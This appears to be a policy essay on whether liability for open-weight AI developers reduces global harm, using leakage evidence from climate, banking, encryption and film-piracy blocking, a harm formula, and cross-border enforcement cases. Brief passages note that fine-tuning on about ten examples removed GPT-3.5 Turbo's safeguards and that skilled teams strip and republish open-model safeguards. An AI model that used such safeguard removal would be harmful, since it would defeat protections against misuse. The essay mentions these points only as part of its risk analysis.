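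The later survey was about a different proposal, to make companies build in backdoors so that police could read encrypted data. Schneier and colleagues argue that such a law would catch only criminals too careless or lazy to change products, while terrorists and organised criminals would switch to foreign ones. Innocent users would mostly stay with the weakened American products. The argument is plausible, and it would mean that the most harmful uses are the first to move to foreign products. But the survey contains no observations of criminals choosing software, and its assessments of quality were based on marketing material.

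The survey also describes how others can continue developing freely available code after its original developers abandon it. TrueCrypt's anonymous developers abandoned the open-source disk encryption program in 2014. At least three successors based on its code were still active at the time of the survey, in France, Germany and Tanzania. Nobody had to relocate to continue the work, because copies of the code were already widely available.

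### Blocking one pirate site, then many

Film piracy offers better evidence on switching, because researchers could follow the same people before and after a rule took effect. British courts ordered the six largest internet providers, which had 98 per cent of the market, to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more video sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. Pirate sites not on the lists stayed open, and anyone could still reach the blocked ones through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

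*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied all three rounds with data from a company that pays people to let it track their browsing. The blocks applied to nearly everyone, so the researchers had no unaffected comparison group. They compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all. If the two groups' behaviour had been changing in parallel and then diverged when the blocks began, the blocks were the likely cause. For 2014 the researchers had individual records of 24,620 people, but for the earlier rounds they had only totals for ten groups of users.

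The Pirate Bay was the most popular pirate site in Britain, and blocking it cut visits to it by at least 80 per cent in every group. People who had used it heavily turned to VPNs and to other torrent sites, which help users copy files from one another. There was no lasting increase in visits to paid streaming services. Other torrent sites gained fewer visits than The Pirate Bay lost. In the group that had used it most, monthly visits to it fell from 231 to 12 per person, while visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103. But visits are a poor measure of piracy, because a single visit can produce several downloads. Danaher and colleagues cite a Dutch study of a similar block that found no lasting fall in piracy overall.

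The larger rounds of blocking worked better. Affected users visited paid streaming services about 8 per cent more than they otherwise would have after the 2013 blocks, and between 7 and 12 per cent more after the 2014 blocks. This was only roughly one extra session per affected user every four to six months. Visits to pirate sites that were not on the 2014 list also fell, which is negative leakage. Danaher and colleagues make no claim about the size of this fall, because visits by heavy users had already been declining slightly before the blocks. Most people who lost their usual site seem to have watched less, or to have found films in ways the tracking missed.

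Danaher and colleagues think the number of blocked sites mattered because switching to a new one takes effort. A pirate has to find a site with good films, learn how it works and trust it not to install malicious software. Someone who loses one site probably knows another, but may not after losing twenty. Visits to unblocked torrent sites did not fall in 2013, as they should have if the long list of blocks had made people fear enforcement. Visits to file-hosting sites, which store films, did fall. Many of the blocked sites were directories of links to those films, so people who lost the directories could no longer find the films easily.

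Earlier research fits this explanation. When authorities shut down Kino.to, a German directory of links, new directories appeared and people pirated more on other sites. The closure of Megaupload, which itself stored more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material, raised digital revenue from Hollywood films by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent. A list of links is easy to replace, but if the files disappear, somebody has to find and upload the films again.

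The British study followed users for only three months after each round, so the effects could have faded as people discovered new sites. The research centre behind it receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association, the American film industry's lobby. Danaher told the news site TorrentFreak, in *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, that he is guaranteed the right to publish his results whatever they are. The finding that the 2012 block failed to increase legal viewing went against the film industry's interests.

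### Substitutes, switching costs and coverage

How good a substitute has to be depends partly on how much the rule weakens the original. Brokat only had to beat the weakened encryption that American companies could export, not the best they could make. Similarly, if liability led American developers to publish weaker open models, a foreign model that few people would otherwise have chosen could become the better option. In banking, by contrast, a distant exempt lender was a poor substitute however much money it had, because it did not know the borrower.

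Switching is harder for some users than for others, but the site-blocking data only partly support the idea that a rule stops casual users and leaves committed ones unaffected. Heavy users did turn to VPNs in 2012 and 2013, but in 2014 they also reduced their use of unblocked pirate sites and moved towards legal services more than light users did. They had a legal alternative, since paid services offer many of the same films. Closed AI models could be a similar alternative for people who want an open model for ordinary work, but they are a much worse one for someone planning a fraud, who would have to get past their safeguards.

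The coverage a rule needs, meaning the share of suppliers it must bind, is also hard to judge. The bank figures show that exempt firms with a tenth of the market can replace a third of what a rule removes, if they are able to expand. A bank must fund each new loan, whereas another download of a model file costs its developer almost nothing. This suggests that a rule for open models would need to cover nearly every good substitute. The British courts' larger rounds of blocking reduced piracy even though they did not cover nearly all pirate sites. They worked because the remaining sites were hard to find and trust, which is not true of a foreign model on a well-known public site.

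The courts also acted on internet providers that served 98 per cent of the market, though they could not reach the pirate sites themselves. Developer liability does not limit users' access to other people's models. The 2012 block is therefore a closer precedent for developer liability than the later blocks, unless the liable developers supply most of the models that people would otherwise use.

### Playing governments against each other over AI

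In banking, encryption and piracy, the rules stayed much the same while people reacted to them, but governments can respond too. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) bases its theory on a game in which they do. The government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad, and companies may then leave the market. The country can end up with no regulation, compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal, depending on the consequences of each choice for the player making it. A company complies, for example, when evasion would leave it worse off.

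When several countries are possible locations, companies can threaten to take their investment to the one with the friendliest rules, and governments that want the investment have a reason to loosen theirs. Governments that insist on their own rules risk splitting the market, because companies must then build a separate product for each country or abandon some of them. Lancieri and his co-authors present this as a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation, with four possible results: many national regimes that tolerate some evasion, harmonised rules, one powerful market setting the standard for everyone, and full fragmentation. Their example of the third is the European Union's requirement for USB-C chargers, which Apple adopted worldwide. They expect AI to move towards fragmentation, with allies cooperating on selected issues.

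Some of the evidence Lancieri and colleagues give is factual. Google left China rather than comply with censorship, and Meta and Apple have delayed or withheld AI products in Europe. Other claims are interpretations, such as the view that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator. Lancieri and colleagues also suggest that President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which withdrew several federal safety measures, may invite companies to move to the United States, but they do not count any that did. Their model, which they call stylised, does not estimate how often companies relocate or how much a stricter rule changes the odds. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a March 2026 article, compares AI developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking further along the coast. It says developers might move to avoid demanding safety audits, but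 gives no example of one that has.

The theory also fits companies that sell a product better than it fits open weights. Lancieri and colleagues reason that when a company withdraws from a country, the country's citizens lose access to the technology but keep the protection of its rules. That holds for a chatbot on the company's own servers. An open-weight developer can close its offices in a country and stop offering downloads there, but people in that country can still get the model from anyone who has a copy.

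## When global risk falls, stays flat or rises

Some activity moved elsewhere in most of the climate, banking and piracy studies, but a rule can still be useful when this happens. Whether liability for open-weight developers would reduce harm worldwide depends on how much use shifts to substitute models and how dangerous those models are. A short formula combines these two factors.

### The basic formula

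Suppose use of reachable developers' open models totals 100 units a year, where a unit is any fixed amount of use, such as a million requests. Each unit causes an expected harm of h, averaged over all uses, most of which are harmless. If a liability rule leads these developers to publish less and use of their models falls by X units, the expected harm from their models falls by X × h.

Some of the users switch to models outside the rule's reach. At a leakage rate of L, they add L × X units of use there. Each of these units causes k × h of harm, where k is the relative hazard, meaning the expected harm per unit of use of the substitute divided by that of the domestic model it replaces. Harm outside the rule's reach therefore rises by L × X × k × h, and the overall result is

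Change in harm = −X × h × (1 − L × k)

Risk falls when L × k is below 1, stays flat when it equals 1 and rises when it is above 1. X and h affect only the size of the change. Predicting the direction therefore doesn't require estimating the total harm open models do, which is very hard to measure.

For example, if X is 40 and h is 1, domestic harm falls by 40. If L is 0.5 and k is 1.5, 20 units of use move and cause 30 units of harm, so total harm falls by 10. If L is 0.8 instead, 32 units move and cause 48 units of harm, so total harm rises by 8. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured L or k for a liability rule on AI developers.

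Risk stays flat when k equals 1/L. At a leakage rate of 14 per cent, the average in the older carbon simulations, a substitute would have to be about seven times as dangerous as the original to cancel the benefit. At the 33 per cent estimated for British banks, it would have to be three times as dangerous, and at 80 per cent only 1.25 times. Liability would therefore raise global risk only if leakage were very high or substitutes were much more dangerous. But it could fall well short of its aim under milder conditions. If L is 0.5 and k is 1.5, leakage cancels three quarters of the intended reduction.

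*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves use from places that someone can partly audit to places that almost nobody can, which is one reason to expect k to be above 1. It cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Both examples are evidence about L because they show people evading restrictions, but neither shows that the evasive use did more harm. The argument about visibility is also weaker for open models than for closed ones, because the developer of a downloaded American model cannot see how people use it either.

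### Care by the developers who stay

In the basic formula, the 60 remaining units of use are as dangerous as before. But liability is also meant to make developers more careful. If it makes each remaining unit safer by c, harm falls by a further (100 − X) × c. With c at 0.2, that is 60 × 0.2 = 12, so the rise of 8 becomes a fall of 4. A c of about 0.13 would cancel the rise.

An open-weight developer has to take most of this care before release. One of the more promising methods is filtering dangerous material out of the training data, because users cannot reactivate knowledge the model never acquired. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, this can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times as effectively as defences added after training, though it may also remove useful capabilities. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier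 Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a user can still supply the missing information by connecting the model to documents or a search tool.

Safeguards added after training are much weaker. Some methods try to make a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading versions. Safeguards that experts can remove may still stop casual misusers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models release decisions and assumes, for illustration, that default safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse. The real figure probably falls over time because, as Tse and colleagues note, once a skilled team has stripped a model's safeguards and published the result, ordinary users only have to download it.

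Developers can also take care by releasing a model in stages. Z.ai, the Chinese company that wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings. It then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. If other developers outside the rule's reach did the same, k would be lower.

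How much care a rule produces depends on its design, so a mild rule could reduce risk where a harsh one would increase it. Under a fault standard, X may be small and c positive, because careful developers can go on publishing. Strict liability may lead some developers to stop publishing altogether. If all of them did, X would be 100. With L at 0.8 and k at 1.5, harm would then rise by 20, and no domestic use would remain to be made safer.

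### Lost protective use

Open models also prevent harm. Defenders can run them on their own computers to look for software flaws or investigate attacks, and can adapt them to their needs. When liability ends some use and nothing replaces it, the protection from that use is lost too. In the example with L at 0.8, 32 of the 40 lost units move elsewhere and 8 disappear. If each of those 8 units had prevented 0.3 units of harm, losing them adds back 2.4 units of harm, so the total fall in harm is 1.6 instead of 4.

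With p for the protection lost per unit, the full formula is

Change in harm = −X × h × (1 − L × k) − (100 − X) × c + X × (1 − L) × p

Here h must include only the harm that use causes. If an analyst has already subtracted the protective benefits from h, adding p counts them twice.

The formula also implies that less leakage isn't always better. When a unit of use stops instead of moving abroad, the world avoids k × h of harm and loses p of protection. In the example, the harm avoided (1.5) is greater than the protection lost (0.3). The reverse would be true for a group made up mainly of security researchers, who cause little harm and prevent a lot.

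Protective use continues when defenders switch to a substitute model. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, so a company in its position could have managed without an American one. Commey cautions that nobody ran matched trials, so we can't tell from the incident how much the open model itself contributed.

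Commey also considers a hostile state that already has an adequate substitute for a model. Withholding the model then deprives defenders of a tool without making the state less capable, so it makes sense only if the casual misuse and irreversible losses it prevents outweigh the lost defence. This reasoning applies only to tasks for which the substitute is good enough.

### Who moves, and where to

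L and k are averages over very different users. Suppose the 40 lost units consist of 36 harmless ones and 4 malicious ones, and each malicious unit causes 10 units of harm, so h is still 1. Half the harmless use and all the malicious use then move to an equally dangerous model, so L is 22/40, or 55 per cent. Harm does not fall, because all the malicious use has moved. But a laboratory that gave both models the same harmful tasks would put k at 1, and the formula would then predict a fall in harm of 18. The formula needs a k of 40/22, or about 1.8, because the people who switched are more dangerous on average than those who used the original.

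Download figures could also mislead in the other direction, making an effective rule look useless. If all the harmless use moves and half the malicious use stops, leakage is 95 per cent but harm falls by half. Testing the models would not correct the mistake unless someone also found out which users had switched.

For this reason, Commey models skilled adversaries, casual misusers and defenders separately. The analysis requires six quantities that nobody has measured, including how many attackers are active only because public release makes misuse easy, so its results depend heavily on the modeller's assumptions. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of inputs. Keeping the AI model under the developer's control was the best policy in 7.7 per cent of combinations when the inputs varied over narrow ranges, and in 32.3 per cent when they varied over wide ones.

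L and k probably rise together, because a substitute that helps misusers more is more dangerous and gives them more reason to switch. When both are uncertain, multiplying their averages can so understate the expected harm. Suppose the available substitute is equally likely to be poor, with L at 0.3 and k at 0.8, or good, with L at 0.9 and k at 2. The averages are 0.6 and 1.4, and their product of 0.84 suggests that harm will fall by 6.4. But L × k is 0.24 in the first case and 1.8 in the second, an average of 1.02, so harm should be expected to rise by 0.8. Analysts should therefore estimate L and k together for each plausible substitute.

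The formula also leaves out users who switch to closed domestic models, so their use counts as causing no harm and giving no protection. Closed models can still cause harm, even with a provider watching for misuse. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers overcame the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early closed model from OpenAI, by fine-tuning it on ten examples for less than $0.20. 20 units of use did not move abroad in the example where harm fell by 10. If 10 of those units went to closed models and caused 0.2 units of harm each, harm would fall by only 8.

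Finally, the formula covers a single period, so it says nothing about when a substitute arrives or what a delay is worth.

### Harm that depends on the most capable model

The formula assumes that harm grows in proportion to use. That is a reasonable approximation for fake sexual images, because more use means more victims. Kapoor and colleagues mention a Telegram bot that used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. They also warn that AI-generated images of child abuse could overwhelm the police. Beyond that point each further image might do more damage than the last, so even here harm may not be exactly proportional to use.

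Other harms depend mainly on the most capable model that anyone can download. If the best open model from anywhere else is at least as capable at a dangerous task as the best domestic one, keeping the domestic model private does not change the risk, however many people would have used it. If the domestic model is more capable, keeping it private reduces the risk until someone else publishes a model that matches it.

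Withholding a domestic model affects only attacks that need more capability than the best foreign model has, but no more than the domestic model has. Suppose the domestic model scores 70 and its best foreign rival scores 60. Without the domestic model, an attack that requires a score of 65 is impossible until a foreign model reaches 65. Withholding the domestic model doesn't affect an attack that requires 50, which the foreign model already makes possible, or one that requires 80, which is beyond both models.

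OpenAI made this kind of comparison before it published two open-weight models in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It first compared the model mainly with a version of DeepSeek R1, then added two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, when they came out during the review. On most tests, at least one existing open model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b's score, and OpenAI concluded that the release was unlikely to advance the field significantly.

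Besides making this comparison, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as it could make it, and found that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability in biology and in cyberattacks. The comparison has a weakness, because an attacker can use different models for different steps. No model led on all the biology tests, and gpt-oss-120b had the highest score on some. If the new model is best at the one step the attacker could not manage, publishing it adds to the risk even though it is no better overall.

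The best model an attacker can run may also be much weaker than the best one available. Commey notes that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors. The larger gpt-oss model needs one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller runs in 16 gigabytes. Withdrawing a small domestic model could therefore hinder an attacker who has only a laptop, even if a much stronger foreign model is free to download.

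Many threats fall between the two types. A biological attack requires a capable enough model, but the chance that somebody succeeds also depends on how many groups try. Making capable models harder to find can therefore reduce risk even if it can't keep them from everyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removing models from hosting sites as a significant barrier for many casual misusers, though motivated ones can still find copies.

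Comparing each release with the best existing model can also hide a large increase in risk over time. If ten successive releases each add 5 per cent to the risk left by the one before, the total risk rises by 63 per cent, even though every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. The safety report warns of this effect, and Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative change as well as each release.

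### "Someone else would do it"

If a developer should escape liability because a foreign rival would supply something just as dangerous, the makers of other harmful products could use the same excuse. The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because somebody else would otherwise take it. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes from Pomona College, Glover defends the view that only consequences matter in such cases. On that view, the developer's excuse is valid if the rival really would supply something just as dangerous. In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, MacAskill (2014) considers two objections to taking morally controversial work, one based on the harm involved and one on personal integrity. Someone who finds either convincing may hold a developer responsible even when L × k is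 1.

Even someone who cares only about consequences should reject the excuse in many cases, because it requires L × k to be at least 1. The competitor must take over nearly all the use, or supply something considerably worse. Todd (2012) argues in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that comparing a person only with an immediate replacement is too simple, because the replacement leaves another job, which someone else fills, and so on down a chain. Similarly, a foreign laboratory that trains a model to replace an American one may take staff and chips from another project, and the American engineers may move to closed models. Download counts for the replacement don't measure these effects.

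Dutch judges have treated the excuse that someone else would step in in two different ways. In November 2024, the Hague Court of Appeal rejected a demand by the environmental group Milieudefensie that Shell cut its emissions by 45 per cent by 2030, including those from customers who burn its fuel. About two thirds of the customers' emissions came from oil and gas that Shell bought from other producers and resold. According to the law firm HFW, the court reasoned that if Shell stopped reselling this fuel, another intermediary would supply it. But the court accepted that limiting production might reduce emissions.

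Phillip Paiement argues in *Towards a Bundle of Duties* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that this ruling contradicts the same court's 2018 decision in the Urgenda case. In that case, the Dutch state argued that stricter targets would make companies move production to countries with laxer rules. The court called this speculative and held that the state had to do what it could, even though it could not solve a global problem alone. Paiement acknowledges that a company differs from a state, and that a trading business moves more easily than an industry.

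The distinction between reselling and producing is useful for AI. A website that hosts a widely copied model is about as easy to replace as a fuel trader, so making that one website liable might achieve little. A laboratory that trains a model stronger than any other is much harder to replace. The excuse that someone else would step in is therefore weakest for developers of the most capable models.

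The argument that stopping would make no difference is also less convincing when several companies use it. Suppose two companies sell a harmful product and either could supply the whole market. If one stops, the other replaces all its sales, so leakage is 100 per cent. If both stop, the harm ends. A rule that binds both would therefore work, even though each can truthfully claim that stopping alone would change nothing. This is a good argument for covering as many developers as possible, but it does little to support a rule for American developers alone if foreign ones are willing and able to replace them.

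The law on this question is unsettled. Milieudefensie's *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* reports that a French court rejected TotalEnergies' claim that imposing a climate obligation on it would be ineffective, though Milieudefensie is not a neutral source. Loyens & Loeff's *Background of the Shell litigation* lists the assessment of effectiveness among the issues now before the Dutch Supreme Court. A judgment is expected in the second or third quarter of 2027, according to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026*. These cases concern orders to cut emissions, so they are only an analogy for lawsuits over damage that an AI model has already helped to cause.

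AI companies have adopted a limited version of the excuse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a clause in OpenAI's policy that allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If every company followed this policy, standards could fall, but only to just above those of the least careful developer, which might still be very low. *Beyond the Binary* describes one company withholding a model for safety reasons while another released a similar or more capable one with few constraints.

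### Compensation for victims

Liability also exists to compensate people who have been harmed, which the formula leaves out. In the example with care included, the 60 remaining domestic units cause 0.8 units of harm each, or 48 in total, and the 32 units that moved cause 1.5 each, also 48 in total. Total harm is 96, slightly less than the original 100, but victims of half of it have a reachable developer to sue. Under a fault standard, those victims would collect only if the developer had been careless. The other victims might have no developer they could sue successfully.

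A legislature could therefore support liability as a way to compensate victims even if it expected L × k to equal 1, though leakage would reduce the number of victims who could collect. A court might also ask whether a particular attacker would have done the same damage with another model. It would need evidence about that attack to decide, because a market-wide leakage rate would not be enough.

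## Which releasers a liability rule can reach

The fall in use of reachable developers' models (X in the formula) depends on how many developers publish less because they fear having to pay. A developer has reason to fear this only if an injured person could collect on a claim. Collecting takes several steps, and a claim that fails at any of them costs the developer little more than its lawyers' fees.

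### From injury to payment

A claimant must first find out who released the model, then choose a court with personal jurisdiction, meaning authority over that defendant. An American state's courts have jurisdiction over companies based in the state. For an outside defendant, the courts look for deliberate dealings with the state that relate to the claim. The claimant must then validly serve the court papers, prove the claim and obtain a judgment. A defendant that ignores the case can lose by default, which spares the claimant much of the proof. Finally, the claimant must collect from bank accounts or other property that a court can seize.

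The only difficult part of a claim against an American company is proving it. Claimants know the company's name and can sue it in an American court, serve it within days, and collect from its assets.

It takes longer to bring a Chinese laboratory with American customers into court. In September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued MiniMax, a Shanghai company, and its Singapore affiliate over Hailuo, a service that generates images and video. Specialists told the studios that serving the papers in China and Singapore could take eight to 24 months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*. In December, the judge threatened to dismiss the case because 90 days had passed since the filing. In April 2026, MiniMax argued that the court had no jurisdiction over it, according to MLex's *MiniMax, Nanonoble move to dismiss studios'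 US copyright case* (2026). The court disagreed and let the copyright claims proceed, according to Loeb & Loeb's case note *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026).

That ruling concerns a service the defendants run themselves. A laboratory that only posts weights on a public website has fewer dealings with any one state. If a laboratory also sells chatbot subscriptions in a state, those sales may not be enough to let the state's courts hear a claim about a downloaded file. Copyright is also federal law, which can let a court count a foreign company's dealings with the whole country. Most injury claims rest on state law, so the company's dealings with a single state matter.

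If a foreign laboratory has no American assets, a claimant may win and still collect nothing. State ownership can be a further obstacle, because foreign governments and their agencies are immune from many American lawsuits.

A liability rule usually can't reach a pseudonymous uploader. A claimant can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the hosting site to hand over its account records, but these may lead only to a disposable email address. Even if the claimant identifies the uploader, that person may have little money to pay damages. The claimant might do better to sue a reachable company that made the upload possible. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a developer can be liable for negligence if its poor security lets an insider steal and misuse a dangerous model. He cites a Florida ruling that a laboratory holding anthrax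 had a duty to guard it against theft and criminal use.

### Collecting from a Chinese manufacturer

Litigation over drywall, or plasterboard, shows how long these steps can take. During a shortage from 2004 to 2006, American builders used Chinese drywall, some of which gave off a foul-smelling gas that corroded wiring and broke appliances. Homeowners sued, and in June 2009 a panel of judges combined the federal cases before the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, in New Orleans. This history comes from *In re: Chinese-Manufactured Drywall* (2020), that court's order approving the last major settlement.

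Knauf, a German group whose Chinese subsidiary made some of the drywall, came to court within weeks. It lost a test trial and agreed in December 2011 to a settlement worth about $1.1 billion. Taishan, a Chinese manufacturer, did not respond, and in May 2010 the judge entered a default judgment of $2.6 million for seven homes. Taishan came to court on the last day to appeal and contested jurisdiction. Thirteen lawyers flew to Hong Kong to question its staff, but disputes among lawyers, witnesses and interpreters ruined the sessions, so the judge went there to supervise a second round. In September 2012 he ruled that the court had jurisdiction. Two appeal panels agreed in 2014, and Justia's *In Re: Chinese-Manufactured Drywall* (2014) summarises the second ruling.

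Taishan still refused to pay. When it missed a hearing about its assets, the judge fined it $40,000 and barred it and its affiliates from doing business in the United States until it took part in the case. Any company that broke the ban would lose a quarter of that year's profits. Taishan returned seven months later and paid the judgment, plausibly because it belonged to a larger group of companies whose American business was under threat. That threat would not move a laboratory with no American business.

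The main settlement, for $248 million, came only in 2019, and the judge approved it in January 2020. After $47.1 million in lawyers' fees and $2.8 million in expenses, about $198 million remained, an average of about $50,000 for each of the 3,948 known claimants. In the Knauf test trial, the court had put the cost of repairing one family's house at about $137,000. Lawyers and staff acting for the Taishan claimants as a group recorded 109,236 hours from 2014 to August 2019, about 55 years of full-time work for one person.

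The judge thought a settlement safer than a larger judgment that might never be paid. Taishan had few or no assets in the United States, and China had no treaty with the United States on enforcing judgments. A Chinese court may enforce a foreign judgment without a treaty, on the basis of reciprocity, but a claimant could hardly count on the court doing so. The judge had also dismissed the claims against Taishan's state-owned parent, CNBM Group, because it was immune from suit.

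Taishan did eventually pay, so the law can reach some foreign companies. But nobody seriously disputed that the drywall was defective, and Taishan had sold it to American buyers. Victims of an AI model might lack both advantages. Homeowners could also sue American builders and importers, who have rough counterparts among the companies that host and deploy models.

### Why the same rule deters one releaser and not another

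A developer that considers only its own gains and losses will release a model if

B > q × D

B is the developer's private benefit from release, such as reputation, new customers or help from outside programmers. D is the expected damages if claimants could always make the developer pay. q is the probability that a claimant gets through every step and the developer has to pay.

The table gives illustrative numbers. Each figure under a step is the chance of passing it after passing the ones before.

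| Releaser | Identify | Jurisdiction and service | Win | Collect | q | D | q × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | $100 million | $30 million |
| Chinese laboratory, US customers | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.12 | $100 million | $12 million |
| Chinese laboratory, no US assets | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.015 | $100 million | $1.5 million |
| Pseudonymous uploader | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.012 | $50,000 | $600 |

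If release is worth $20 million to each of the three companies, the American company withholds its model and both Chinese laboratories publish. The uploader can lose at most the $50,000 he or she owns, so even a small personal satisfaction is enough reason to publish.

Larger damages would not solve this problem, because they would deter domestic developers well before foreign ones. On these numbers, the American company stops publishing once expected damages pass about $67 million, the Chinese laboratory with customers at about $167 million, and the Chinese laboratory without assets at $1.3 billion.

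Delay widens the gap, because to a company that discounts future payments at 8 per cent a year, a payment due in ten years costs less than half as much as the same payment today. An American company also has to pay to defend itself even against claims that fail, whereas a laboratory with nothing in the United States can ignore them. But a foreign laboratory that hopes to win American customers or investors later has something to lose, so its q is higher than its present assets suggest.

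### Safer release, delay, hosted access or no release

A developer that the rule can reach may also make its model safer or limit access to it, rather than publish it as planned or withhold it. Suppose the American company could spend $5 million on filtering dangerous material out of its training data, which would cut expected damages to $60 million. Under a fault standard, this care might also reduce the chance of losing in court from 0.3 to 0.1. After subtracting the $5 million for filtering and $6 million in expected liability from the $20 million benefit, open release would be worth $9 million, compared with a $10 million loss without filtering. Offering access only through the company's own servers, with a benefit of $12 million and a 0.3 chance of paying $20 million, would be worth $6 million, so the company would choose the safer open release.

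Under strict liability, the chance of losing would stay at 0.3, so the company would lose $3 million on the safer release, and hosted access would become its best choice. The company could also delay publication until defences improve, giving up some of the benefit, or release nothing.

These results depend on how easily victims can prove which model an attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that a hosted service can keep records of use, while victims of a cyberattack will often struggle to show that a particular open model contributed to it. This gives a developer a reason to choose the riskier form of release. Suppose victims of the open model could prove their case one time in ten, and victims of the hosted model six times in ten. Under strict liability, publishing the model as planned would be worth 20 − 10 = $10 million, the safer release $9 million and hosted access nothing. Liability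 would then encourage careless open release, contrary to the first premise of the leakage argument. Ramakrishnan notes that under a fault standard, the developer must also weigh the risk that a court will find it negligent for choosing the riskier form without good reason.

He also warns that liability can discourage developers from testing. Test records may show that a company was careful, but claimants can also use them as evidence that the company knew of a danger, which can lead to punitive damages. A liability rule could therefore produce less care than expected, even from the developers it reaches.

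### A formal model of penalties and openness

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to study a related decision, in which a company chooses how open to make its general-purpose model on a scale from 0 to 1. A second company adapts the model for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. A regulator sets a minimum level of openness and fines the first company if its model falls short. The European Union's AI Act is a little like this, because it exempts open-source models from some duties.

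More openness means less licensing revenue and higher costs of documenting and releasing the model. It also saves the developer hosting costs and improves its reputation. In the model, a developer that would otherwise stay closed opens up to the threshold only if

penalty > threshold × (lost revenue + release costs − reputational gain − hosting savings)

where the amounts in brackets are those for a fully open model. If they are 50, 20, 10 and 5, the bracket comes to 55. A threshold of 0.5 then requires a penalty above 27.5. At a penalty of 20, the developer stays closed and pays.

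A liability rule can make both the developer and a second company that improves its model worse off without making the model any more open. If the penalty and the threshold are both very high, the developer may withdraw the model. When the original model is weak, a well-chosen rule can benefit both companies, because the second company's improvements increase the revenue they share. When the model is strong, the rule can at most transfer money from the developer to the second company. Without a rule, developers tend to keep stronger models closed, since they can already sell access to them.

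Liability for releases charges developers for opening a model instead of for keeping it closed. Qiu and colleagues do not solve this case, but their comparison of costs suggests which developers would respond. Developers of the strongest models often prefer to stay closed anyway, so liability would change little for them. It would mainly affect developers whose models are weaker or whose reputations gain a lot from openness, and substitutes for weaker models are presumably easier to find.

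The model leaves out most of what matters for leakage. Its penalty is certain, whereas damages depend on whether harm occurs and whether claimants can collect. It has only one developer, so no foreign rival can take over the market. It also treats openness as generally beneficial and does not count misuse. Qiu and colleagues leave competition between several developers to future work. Their result is useful evidence that a penalty can fail to change a release decision, but they do not estimate X.

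### Whether giving a model away is a defence

The law professor Bryan Choi argues that giving a model away does not excuse its developer from liability. In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi (2025) compares donated code with donated food and blood. Under the common law, which judges develop through their decisions, a donor's charity makes no difference to liability. Legislatures have given donors some protection by statute, but it is limited. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) argues that the supposed immunity of open-source AI revives a discredited doctrine that once shielded charities from lawsuits. In his view, the public benefit of a free model does not remove the reasons for requiring due care.

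In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) also wants the same standards for open and closed developers, with a narrow exception for research. To qualify, a developer would have to be a non-profit working mainly on science, forbid commercial use, require users to share their own versions on the same terms, and give access only to verified researchers at non-profit institutions. The last condition rules out publishing weights for anyone to download, so the exception would not protect open-weight releases.

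Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Unbundling AI Openness*, would place liability on organisations instead of individual contributors, who often cannot foresee how others will use their work. Large companies such as Meta would bear the most, and smaller organisations and universities would get protection scaled to their resources. This would match liability to the ability to pay, but it could also encourage companies to avoid liability by arranging for loosely organised groups of volunteers to publish models for them.

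Choi's argument concerns ordinary duties of care and is stronger for negligence than for product liability, a separate body of law covering defective products. Product liability applies to commercial sale or distribution. Ramakrishnan thinks it arguably covers a company that publishes a model to promote its other business, but almost certainly not someone who publishes one without a commercial motive. Negligence would apply to both unless a court made an exception for policy reasons. A hobbyist uploader might therefore escape product liability even if a claimant found them.

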